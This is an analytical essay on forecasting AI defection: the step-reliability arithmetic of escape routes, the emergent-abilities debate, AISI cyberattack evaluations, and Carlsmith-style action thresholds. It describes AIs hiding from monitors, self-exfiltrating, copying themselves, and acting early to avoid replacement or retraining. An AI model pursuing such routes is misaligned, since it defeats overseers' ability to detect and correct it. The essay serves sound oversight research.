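Two other effects make attempts depend on one another. Overseers who notice a failure may repair the weakness it exposed, which makes later attempts harder even if they leave the system running. The system may also learn from a failure nobody noticed, which makes later attempts easier. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that its formula doesn't cover procedures that change after each attempt. A figure of 63% is therefore a poor estimate for most real deployments, though it is fair for 100 identical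 attempts that nobody is watching.

### Whether the onset looks abrupt

Suppose a route takes 100 steps, all necessary and equally reliable. The route works 10% of the time if each step works 97.7% of the time, and 90% of the time if each step works 99.9% of the time.

| Measure of a single step | Route works 10% of the time | Route works 90% of the time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.2 percentage points |
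| Errors per 1,000 steps | 23 | 1 | About 22 times fewer |
| Level on the logistic scale | 3.76 | 6.86 | 3.10 units |

On the first measure, this onset is extremely abrupt, because an improvement of 2.2 points turns probable failure into probable success. On the logistic scale, it is only moderately sharper than the onset of a single step, which spans 4.39 units. The number of errors halves more than four times, which could take years or weeks depending on how fast models improve. To estimate how much time she has, an overseer needs a scale on which progress has been roughly steady, so that she can convert the onset's width into months.

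Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use similar arithmetic to argue that small gains on short tasks can produce large gains on long ones. If each step works with a chance of p, a model has an even chance of completing this many steps without a mistake:

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable on each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 693. This calculation assumes that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. In an experiment on how models actually behave, they received a list of words with a number attached to each, were told which words to look up, and had to keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but in one set of tests even the best model's accuracy fell below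 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones.

That effect makes failures cluster, so an overseer can't calculate the success rate of a long route by raising the success rate of its first step to a power. Among the 2025 models tested, those trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Many real plans also leave room to correct mistakes, so each step can succeed on the first attempt or after a correction, which makes the route more reliable than the formula suggests.

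### The dispute over emergent abilities

The choice of measure was also central to a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

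Schaeffer and colleagues' main example was arithmetic. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and here can be single digits. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and each has probability p of being right, the score is roughly p^L. With five tokens, improving p from 60% to 90% raises the score from 8% to 59%. When they instead counted how many tokens were wrong, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly rather than suddenly. They also gave the models more questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. In a large public collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

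They admit that tokens aren't really independent, and they explicitly don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Later work suggests that some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests using continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only when the model's training loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values and found that some learned a task while others failed at it, with few in between. The split also appeared with a continuous measure.

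The last result matters for defection because the average score over many models can rise smoothly while each individual model's score jumps, if a larger size only makes a model more likely to learn the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found such jumps during the training of small models with up to 410 million parameters, and traced them to the moment when a model learned which parts of its input to attend to. Nobody knows whether this happens with the abilities an AI would need to defect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

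An overseer can choose her measure without settling the dispute. The all-or-nothing measure is the relevant one because the outcome is all-or-nothing. Partial credit makes sense for arithmetic homework, but an AI that completes 95 of the 100 steps in an escape and is then caught has failed, and has probably shown its overseers what it was trying to do. A smoother measure can also understate how wrong an answer is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has made only one token error, but its answer is off by 7,000.

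The smooth measures are still useful for prediction. When tested on the whole route, systems almost always fail until shortly before the onset, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 trials. The reliability of the separate steps starts rising much earlier. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with continuous measures or else running a great many trials. An overseer can use the reliability of the steps to estimate when the onset will come, as long as she judges whether it has come by success on the whole route.

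## Judging whether the onset will be sudden or gradual

The width of an onset is a range of capability, but an overseer wants to know how many months the onset will take. People who work on AI safety disagree about this, and much of the recent debate concerns one story.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a company that sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 AI chips. During the run, Sable develops aims of its own. It can escape by copying itself, persuade people, do AI research and design viruses, and it combines these abilities to defeat humanity. Critics including the philosopher Will MacAskill object that Sable gains its abilities suddenly, with little warning, whereas actual progress in AI has been gradual.

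*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into a period before, when AI can neither kill everybody nor resist having its goals changed, and a period after, when it would succeed if it tried to kill everybody. A commenter quotes this definition under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post by Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI. An AI that could resist having its goals changed but couldn't kill everybody belongs to neither period. An AI copy that stayed hidden for a year might be in that position, and a large part of the dispute is over how long AI systems will remain in it.

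### The last missing piece

Defenders of the Sable story reply that a system's intelligence can rise gradually while its chance of beating an opponent rises fast, and they often use chess as a comparison. According to Andy Jones of Anthropic, chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a program in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

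These figures don't quite fit together. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, the standard formula for its expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year to do it in ten. Either way, the change took a decade or more, and anyone could track it by playing more games.

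The chance of winning rises more sharply with skill in a long match than in a single game. In a 25-game match with no draws, it goes from 10% to 90% over only about 177 Elo points, or three and a half years at the same pace. Defection might be like this if an AI could lose some encounters and make up for them later. But a system that has to stay hidden can lose everything the first time somebody notices it, so it needs every step to work. That requirement makes the threshold at most about 30% sharper than it is for a single ability.

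The rest of the argument is that the abilities in the story, such as persuasion and AI research, may arrive close together, because they all seem to depend on general intelligence and none has to be far beyond the best people. An ordinary-looking improvement could then supply the last missing ability and make a harmless system dangerous. If one ability arrives much later than the rest, the others will have kept improving in the meantime.

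If the four abilities arrive together, an overseer should see each of them working about half the time before a route that needs all four works even 10% of the time. If one arrives later than the others, the route's success rate will rise hardly more suddenly than that ability's success rate does.

The consequences are worse when one ability develops later than the rest, though. Suppose that staying hidden for a year takes a score of 5 on all four abilities in the running example, and that secretly gaining control of a large company takes 5 for concealment and 8 for the other three. A system that gains one point on every ability per unit of time becomes able to hide three units of time before it can control the company. In that interval, its overseers might find a hidden copy and learn from it. A system that already scores 9 on everything except concealment becomes able to do both as soon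 as its concealment reaches 5.

People can also prepare during the time when AI systems still lack the last capability they need to defect successfully. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest at least one way to respond if a model turns out to be superhumanly persuasive, which is to limit how much and how fast it can write. This partly answers those who expect a sudden onset, who doubt that anyone would know what to do after learning that a model had such a capability.

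Some people also worry about abilities that nobody is testing. For instance, models have become fairly good at persuading other models to ignore their safety rules, although nobody trained them to. Whether an untested ability makes the onset earlier depends on its place in the formula. If every route to defection needs the ability and the system lacks it, the system is safer than its test results suggest. If the ability can replace one the system lacks, the system may already have a route.

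### Automated AI research

A system that is good at AI research might be able to train missing abilities into itself or a successor rather than wait for them. In the formula for a route, "concealment" would then become "concealment, or the skill and time to develop it", and every other ability on the list would change in the same way. A system with several serious weaknesses could therefore still be close to the onset.

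Morris and colleagues think that unusual strength in coding and AI research, or in learning new skills, could point to this kind of self-improvement. They note that writing and running code slows much AI research, so a system could speed up research without having good ideas of its own. Even a system that only scheduled experiments well and made programs run efficiently would let researchers get more out of the chips they have.

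Barak thinks that self-improvement is the only story that could produce a true break, but he sets a demanding condition for it. Each model has to train a more intelligent successor without human help, using less computing power than its own training took. Suppose the first model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the one before:

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 months

All the successors together take eight months, far longer than Sable's 16 hours but still too short for an overseer who needs a year to build a better monitor. Barak also doubts that the halving could go on for long. Much more efficient hardware requires new chips and new data centres, which take time to build. Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mostly let researchers use more of the computing power they already had. He expects AI's help with research to keep progress on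 its present exponential path.

Automated research could make an onset sudden in calendar time even if it still spanned the same range of capability. An onset that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks if progress became ten times as fast. This seems a better reason to expect a sudden onset than the comparison with chess, because it would apply even if the abilities needed for defection would otherwise have arrived years apart.

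Training works less well for abilities that are hard to check, as Toner's doubts about it suggest. A system training itself in concealment would also have to keep its overseers from noticing or understanding the training, which already takes some skill at concealment. It would need much less skill if the overseers let AI run most of their research.

### One chance or many

Barak objects that treating takeover as a single event "brushes a lot under the carpet". Skills in cyberattacks and biological weapons will probably mature at different times. It also isn't clear what would count as taking over, since an AI might gain control of a company, of North Korea or of the United States. He expects long gaps between an AI that equals a top hacker of 2025, one that equals a top team and one that equals the best-equipped governments. Defenders will have AI too. Today's systems aren't perfect at anything,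 so he doubts that they would be perfect at hiding bad aims. He therefore expects a series of increasingly large failures long before one that kills everybody. He doesn't conclude that AI will be safe, because people may see the failures and still not fix the cause.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* also distinguishes between outcomes that the word "takeover" covers. A system in ordinary use might quietly sabotage its developer's computer security or safety research. A more capable one might escape the developer's control. To take over the world, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which would be hard even if the developer had been completely reckless. Each outcome has its own onset, so catching a system at sabotage could alert people before any system was able to escape.

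The author of the Redwood essay nevertheless expects risk to rise rapidly around the time AI can replace much of human intellectual work, because several things change together. More capable systems may be more likely to have bad aims that nobody detects. Companies will also give them more access and check less of what they do. The author offers these guesses for a company that makes no special effort against hidden bad aims:

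| What the AI can do | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Do AI research with no useful human help | 25% |

The numbers, which the author calls very uncertain, combine the chance that a system has bad aims with the chance that it succeeds. Still, they show how someone can believe in both separate stages and a steep rise. Access is another reason to expect a sudden onset, since a company can change permissions much faster than it can train a model.

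Several replies under Barak's post accept that progress is continuous but deny that this gives people many chances. One commenter suggests that present methods gradually change the probability of failure without limiting its size. If the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1% to 10%, the trend is smooth, but the first catastrophe is still full-scale. A forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario also expects continuous progress, but so fast that no AI will take over its company's data centre and get caught before another succeeds permanently.

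In another reply, a critic supposes that systems with bad aims can reliably hide them above some capability level X, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only the systems below X, and would have to hope that their findings still held at Y. In the running example, this means concealment arrives early. If concealment arrived last, at time 9, a system that tried anything before then would probably get caught. If concealment arrived at time 2 and exfiltration at time 9, a system could try and fail to escape for seven units of time without anyone noticing. So Barak and this critic disagree mainly about when concealment arrives relative to the other abilities.

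A gradual change can also cause an abrupt one if the process reinforces itself. One commenter compares this to exponential growth, which dies out when the growth factor r is below 1 and continues without limit when r is above 1. Suppose that each escaped copy of an AI makes an average of r further copies before somebody removes it. One escape leads to an average of ten copies in total if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.99. The copies always die out eventually when r is below 1, but they may never die out when it is above 1.

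The size of the disaster therefore has a sharp threshold at r = 1, but its probability rises gradually. If the number of further copies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the descendants of a single escaped copy have a 10% chance of surviving indefinitely when r is 1.05 and a 90% chance only when r reaches 2.56. People who expect a sudden jump and people who expect a gradual rise could both be right about the same system, if the first group means the size of the disaster and the second means its probability.

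### Whether smooth systems are riskier

If successful defection takes many abilities, a system with serious gaps ought to be safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that needs people to make up for its weaknesses, because it can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields alone. This arguably makes it less likely than a smooth system to get out of control by itself. They see other dangers in jagged systems, such as a brilliant programmer with so little common sense that it pursues a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They give no data for the comparison and call for research into how jaggedness relates to real risks.

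Their suggestion depends on which routes are available. Suppose each of four abilities has to reach a score of 5. Each of the two smooth systems below has the same score on all four. Each of the two jagged systems scores three points above its own average on concealment and persuasion, and three points below it on exfiltration and resource acquisition.

| What defection takes | Smooth, average 4 | Jagged, average 4 | Smooth, average 6 | Jagged, average 6 |
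|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four abilities | Unable | Unable | Able | Unable |
| Concealment and persuasion | Unable | Able | Able | Able |
| Either concealment or persuasion | Unable | Able | Able | Able |

An evenly capable system can complete every route to defection if its average capability is above the required level, and none if it is below. Unevenness can therefore only make a system safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. The suggestion that jagged systems are safer is right for fairly capable systems whose only routes are long, but wrong for a weaker system with one or two great strengths and a short route, such as a system that somebody has already released.

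Morris and colleagues count a jagged system's dependence on people as a safeguard, because people who have to step in are likely to notice more. This is true of an engineer who reviews each stage of a plan, but less so of a contractor who pays a bill or carries out an instruction without knowing its purpose.

### A 32-step test

There is no public record of AI systems becoming able to carry out a complete defection, but there is one of them becoming able to complete a long simulated cyberattack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The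 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten runs, none of which can have finished the attack, because Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, the reliability of each step is the completion rate to the power of 1/32. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

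| Model | Runs finished | Completion rate | Implied reliability of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% (0% to 31%) | At most 96.4% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 30% (7% to 65%) | 96.3% (91.9% to 98.7%) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 60% (26% to 88%) | 98.4% (95.9% to 99.6%) |

Ten runs give little evidence about small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes between them would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. Such figures also move easily. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's post in May gives 3. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance, since two equally good models would differ by that much only about 1% of the time.

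The average number of steps can be used to check whether all steps are equally hard. If they are, and a run ends at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies that each step succeeds 95.3% of the time and about 22% of runs finish. Opus 4.6 would then have had about a 9% chance of finishing none of its ten runs. For Mythos Preview in April, an average of 22 steps implies that 46% of runs would finish, whereas 30% actually did.

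Both models therefore got further on average than their completion rates would suggest. Luck could explain either gap, but so could a bottleneck. If every run of Opus 4.6 had reached step 16 and got stuck at step 17, its average would be 16 and its completion rate zero. If the steps were equally hard, the runs would instead stop at many different points, about a third of them before step 8. The individual stopping points would therefore be more informative than the average.

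A model may also do worse the longer a run goes on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that one can't tell from the path of a run whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. An overseer could find out by starting the model just past the step where it stalled. If it then finished, the step was the obstacle. A model with that weakness could improve abruptly once it learned the missing skill, whereas one that loses its way in long plans might fail a little later with each version.

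These calculations simplify how the runs work. A model can retry a step until it has used up its 100 million tokens, so a step's "reliability" is the chance that the model gets past it before the tokens run out. AISI found that performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens could reach the onset earlier with the same model.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. If doubling the length means halving the errors per step, going from a 10% to a 90% completion rate on this test would take about 21 months. At that rate, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos Preview should have taken about seven months, but it took about three. AISI also found that the newest models had exceeded its earlier trends, though it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated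 jump or the start of a faster trend. It points out that the later gain came from a new version of the same model, so an overseer who tests only new releases could miss a similar gain.

AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The 95% intervals for their success rates have lower bounds of 72% and 74%.

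Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build, and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its builders had expected it to last much longer. To an overseer with only these three models to go by, the onset looks instantaneous whether capability jumped or rose steadily between two models, because nobody has tested anything in between.

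The tests also leave out most of what a defecting AI would need. AISI gave the models network access or a starting point inside the network, told them to attack, and switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards. Nobody defended the networks, and in the 32-step test a model wasn't penalised for setting off an alarm. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, warned that the December result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. So the tests show a rapid onset for breaking into networks but provide almost no evidence about concealment, which was the bottleneck for both hidden routes in the running example.

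### Judging a new case

An overseer with a new model should begin by finding out which of the abilities needed for defection it will gain last. She can supply each missing ability in turn and see whether the route to defection then works. AISI came close to doing this by mistake in December, when a faulty setting gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Mathur reports that AISI now plans to run the test from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. If a model fails from outside but succeeds from inside, the ability holding it back is getting into the network.

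She then needs to know how fast that ability is improving, which determines how often she should test. If an onset takes three months and she tests every six, there is an even chance that no test will fall within it. For downloadable models, she can also look at what the best closed models could do a few months ago. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, though it warned that they might take longer to match the more recent jumps.

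Whether an observer would notice a partial success depends on which abilities the system still lacks. A system that can copy itself out but can't hide will leave a copy that somebody can find. One that can hide but can't persuade may give itself away when an employee reports a strange request. The hardest case is a system that can already hide and needs only money or computing power, because it can fail repeatedly without anybody knowing. An absence of incidents is then poor evidence that the onset is far away, and the observer would have to test for the missing ability directly.

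## Estimating when the AI would choose to act

To predict when an AI would try to defect, an overseer needs to know its abilities, what it wants, what it would lose by failing, and how well it judges its own chances. An AI may never try even if it could succeed, or may try even though it would almost certainly fail. Similarly, most bank cashiers could walk out with the day's takings but never do, and many people are in prison for robberies that had little chance of working.

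### What has to be true before an AI tries

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for AIs to "go rogue" into agency, motivation and incentives. He uses "go rogue" to mean seeking power in ways nobody intended.

To choose to defect, an AI first needs agency, meaning that it can make plans and those plans drive what it does. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effect on anyone's business. The AI also has to stick to its plan, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do. And it has to consider defecting in the first place. Most employees never think of embezzling money and would reject the idea if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never have thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would do it as soon as the idea occurred to him.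 If an AI is like the sociopath, its overseer is relying on it to keep making the mistake of not considering defection.

To have a motive to defect, the AI has to care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. If it only cares about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, it may not have time to benefit from breaking into extra computers. Carlsmith expects developers to create most of these conditions on purpose, because an assistant that can run a week-long project has to plan, persist and aim at a result. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short.

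Even an AI that meets all these conditions needs an incentive. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on four things:

- Satisfaction is how much she likes her present job and life.
- Ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms.
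- Inhibition is how much she dislikes what she would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid trying and failing.

### The action threshold

These four attitudes can be turned into a rule for when to act. Suppose the AI values success at V, failure at F and continued cooperation at N, with V the highest and F the lowest. If it thinks an attempt has a chance p of succeeding, it should prefer to try when:

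pV + (1 − p)F > N

Solving for p gives:

p > (N − F) ÷ (V − F)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the chance of success above which defecting looks better to the AI than continuing to cooperate.

| Situation | V | N | F | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is half as good as success | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| The same, but failure is much worse | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Cooperation offers almost nothing | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |

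The AI acts when its odds of success exceed (N − F)/(V − N), the ratio of what it would lose by failing to what it would gain by succeeding. In the last row, it has 0.05 to lose and 0.95 to gain, so it acts when its odds are better than 1 to 19.

The formula reduces Carlsmith's framework to one payoff per outcome, which leaves some things out. He doesn't assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value, and an AI that treated "don't lie" as an absolute rule couldn't assign lying a finite penalty. If the AI can assign a finite penalty to breaking a rule, the formula can include it. A penalty of c, applied whether or not the attempt works, raises the threshold by c ÷ (V − F). In the first row of the table, a penalty of 0.3 raises it from 50% to 80%. A penalty of 0.6 raises it to 110%, so no chance of success would be high enough.

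Failure can also have different consequences. The employee might fail to get into the payment system without anyone finding out, or she might go to prison. Suppose an AI carries on as before if its failure goes unnoticed, which it values at 0.5, and is shut down if overseers notice, which it values at 0. If success is worth 1 and overseers notice a share d of failures, the threshold becomes d ÷ (1 + d). That is 50% if they notice every failure, 9% if they notice one in ten and 1% if they notice one in a hundred. Better concealment therefore lowers the threshold as well as raising the AI's chance of success.

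Overseers can change the AI's options or its motives, and Carlsmith thinks people who write about AI safety pay too little attention to combining the two. Societies, for example, prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Better security lowers p, while making cooperation more satisfying for the AI raises N. Making failure more unpleasant would also raise the threshold, but he urges great care with that, for both ethical and practical reasons.

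An overseer shouldn't confuse the action threshold with r, the success rate she chose when defining ability. If she sets r at 50% and the AI's action threshold is 5%, she will call the AI unable to defect during a long period when it is willing to try.

That period is shorter when the onset is sharper. On the logistic scale used earlier, a single ability takes 4.04 units to go from a 5% chance of success to a 75% chance, while a route that needs four aligned abilities takes only 2.70. When the onset is sharp, the AI's chance of success passes all the plausible thresholds in quick succession, so an overseer who doesn't know the AI's motives can predict the timing of its first attempt more precisely.

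### Why a decisive advantage makes prediction easier

Much of the classic writing on AI risk contains little about these calculations, which Carlsmith attributes to its focus on an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. In the extreme case he considers, the AI can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Because success is easy, p is close to 1 and the AI hardly needs to worry about failure. Because there are many ways to succeed, an AI that objects to one can use another. In this extreme case, the AI only has to prefer having taken over to its best alternative, which is a weak condition. Bostrom even discusses an AI that takes over the world to be more certain that it has made a single paperclip.

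Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he doesn't take this for granted, because developers could already have used slightly weaker AIs to improve security and monitoring.

He also notes that succeeding easily is different from having many paths to success, though he expects the two to go together. They may not in an AI with uneven capabilities, which might have one route that works nearly every time and no other. A single inhibition could then stop it.

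In the running example, the only route available at time 6 is the open copy, which needs exfiltration, persuasion and resource acquisition. If the system has a strong inhibition against copying itself, it has to wait until time 9, when it could persuade a helper to do the copying, provided it doesn't mind someone else doing it. An inhibition against manipulating people would also delay it until time 9, when it could make a hidden copy by itself. With both inhibitions it has no route, because every route uses exfiltration or persuasion. The overseer can therefore use the blocking sets she worked out for missing abilities to identify which inhibitions matter most.

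Some people doubt that inhibitions would hold, because a clever AI might find a plan very similar to the forbidden one that technically follows its rule. For example, it might mislead people in a way that doesn't fit its own idea of lying. Carlsmith replies that this may not be so hard to solve if developers have good control over the AI's inhibitions. They could add others against manipulation, hacking and anything people would immediately object to.

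Inhibitions are much less likely to stop an AI that has many routes to successful defection. Suppose each route has an 80% chance of requiring something the AI refuses to do. An AI with one route then has an 80% chance of being blocked, but if it has ten unrelated routes, the chance that all ten are blocked is only about 11%. Inhibitions that work well in a jagged system may therefore give people little protection from its more versatile successor.

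### Reasons to act early

In the treacherous turn, the AI waits until it is strong. Waiting makes sense if it expects a better chance of success later, because N then includes the value of that chance. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the AI expects to have a 90% chance of success next year. Cooperating for now is then worth at least 0.9, so the AI won't act today unless its chance is already above 90%.

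A rival can make waiting the worse choice, as Sotala argues. Suppose an AI would have a 90% chance of success if it waited and no rival acted first, but there is an 80% chance that another AI acts first and leaves it with nothing. Waiting then gives it only an 18% chance of success (0.2 × 0.9), so it should act today if its chance of succeeding now is 20%.

Expecting to be replaced has a similar effect. Developers regularly replace their models, so a model that waits for better abilities may be replaced by a successor that gets them instead. Bostrom's AI that didn't mind being terminated expected its successor to have similar goals, so it could wait. An AI that expects a successor with different goals has a reason to act sooner, as does one that expects retraining to change its own goals. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and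 Yampolskiy, 2017) summarises Bostrom's reason, which is that an AI will probably achieve more of its present goals if its future self still has them.

If the AI's chance of success is rising, it has to weigh the improvement against the risk of losing its opportunity. Suppose its level rises by one unit a month on the logistic scale, success is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth nothing. Rivals or replacement end its prospects at a steady rate of h per month. On a logistic curve, the chance of success grows at a proportional rate of 1 − p per month, so waiting pays as long as 1 − p is greater than h. The best time to act is when:

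p = 1 − h

If h is 0.1, which means about a 10% risk of losing the opportunity each month, the AI waits until its chance of success reaches 90%. If h is 0.5 (about a 39% monthly risk), it acts at 50%. If h is 0.95 (about a 61% monthly risk), it acts at 5%.

An AI can also act earlier if it has an aim short of world domination, such as the freedom of action that Sotala mentions. Suppose an AI values freedom at 0.7, domination at 1, cooperation at 0.5 and failure at 0. Its action threshold is 71% for freedom, higher than the 50% for domination, because it values freedom less. But if it has an 80% chance of getting free and only a 10% chance of dominating the world, it will try for freedom now.

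Sotala gives "very low to very high" as the range of capability at which an AI might stop cooperating. His scenario for the low end is "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build prototypes whose abilities are still limited and whose values conflict with human ones. Many of these AIs reason that another prototype may be more capable, so they expect to do even worse by cooperating than by defecting, and they defect although they know they will probably fail. Some of them cause a catastrophe before people contain them.

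Such wars might be less attractive to the AIs than this suggests. Carlsmith points out that a world damaged in the takeover may be worth less to the AI that wins it, and that an AI which needs allies with different values will probably have to share. In the first row of the earlier table, sharing the gains equally with one ally would halve V to 0.5, no more than the value of cooperation, so even certain success would not make defection worthwhile. In the last row, sharing would only raise the threshold from 5% to 10%, so a desperate AI would still have a reason to join an alliance that a contented one would refuse.

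### Misjudging its own chances

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate. Carlsmith says that an AI's view of its options depends on its model of its own capabilities and environment, and that model can be wrong. An AI that overestimates its chances acts too soon by its own standards, and one that underestimates them acts too late or not at all.

Evidence so far suggests that language models overestimate their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident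 as they progressed. Experiencing failure made some models more realistic, but not others.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. The models chose badly because they overestimated their chances of success. This gives some support to the action-threshold formula, as long as the overseer uses the AI's own estimate of its chance of success rather than its actual chance.

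An AI's estimate of its chance of success can be far from the real chance. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate after the work was over, when the real rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting reduced the agents' overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. In odds, the model estimated about 3.3 to 1 when the real figure was about 0.28 to 1, an overestimate of roughly twelvefold. If an AI with an action threshold of 50% overestimated its odds of successful defection by the same factor, it would act when its real chance was only about 8%.

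That was the largest gap in the study. Neither study asked models how likely they were to defect successfully, and both predate the leading models of late 2026. An AI may judge its chances better or worse when people are trying to stop it.

The AI's self-assessment may also be as uneven as its skills. Suppose a route needs four abilities, and the AI thinks each works 95% of the time. It would estimate its overall chance at 81%. If it is right about three of them but the fourth, concealment, works only 30% of the time, its true chance is 26%. Underestimating an ability can make the AI wait too long. If each of the four works 90% of the time, the route works 66% of the time. An AI that thought one of them worked only half the time would estimate 36%. With a threshold of 50%, it would pass up an attempt that would probably succeed.

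Concealment may be the hardest of the four abilities for an AI to judge. It can test a program by running it, but when its overseers say nothing, it can't tell whether they missed what it did or noticed and kept quiet. An overseer who doesn't reveal everything she catches therefore makes the AI's estimate less reliable. Her silence might reassure an overconfident AI but worry a cautious one.

### Stumbling before turning

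An AI that acts too soon may reveal its aims while people can still stop it. Baum and colleagues coined "sordid stumble" for Goertzel's view that a badly intentioned AI will give itself away first. They trace his disagreement with Bostrom to the stage when an AI has realised it needs to pretend but is still less intelligent than people. Goertzel thinks people would see through the pretence.

In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel describes two conditions under which he expects an AI to adopt human values sincerely instead of faking them. People must teach it those values consistently, through real interaction, as it grows from below human level to human level. It must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. He compares this to how people who live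 in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt its values. He accepts that his thesis may be truer of some AI designs than of others and that it is far from proven.

The condition about spare computing power seems the least secure, because developers now let many models reason at length before they answer. The argument also treats intelligence as a single level. A system with uneven capabilities might be below human level at most things and still deceive well enough to keep up the pretence.

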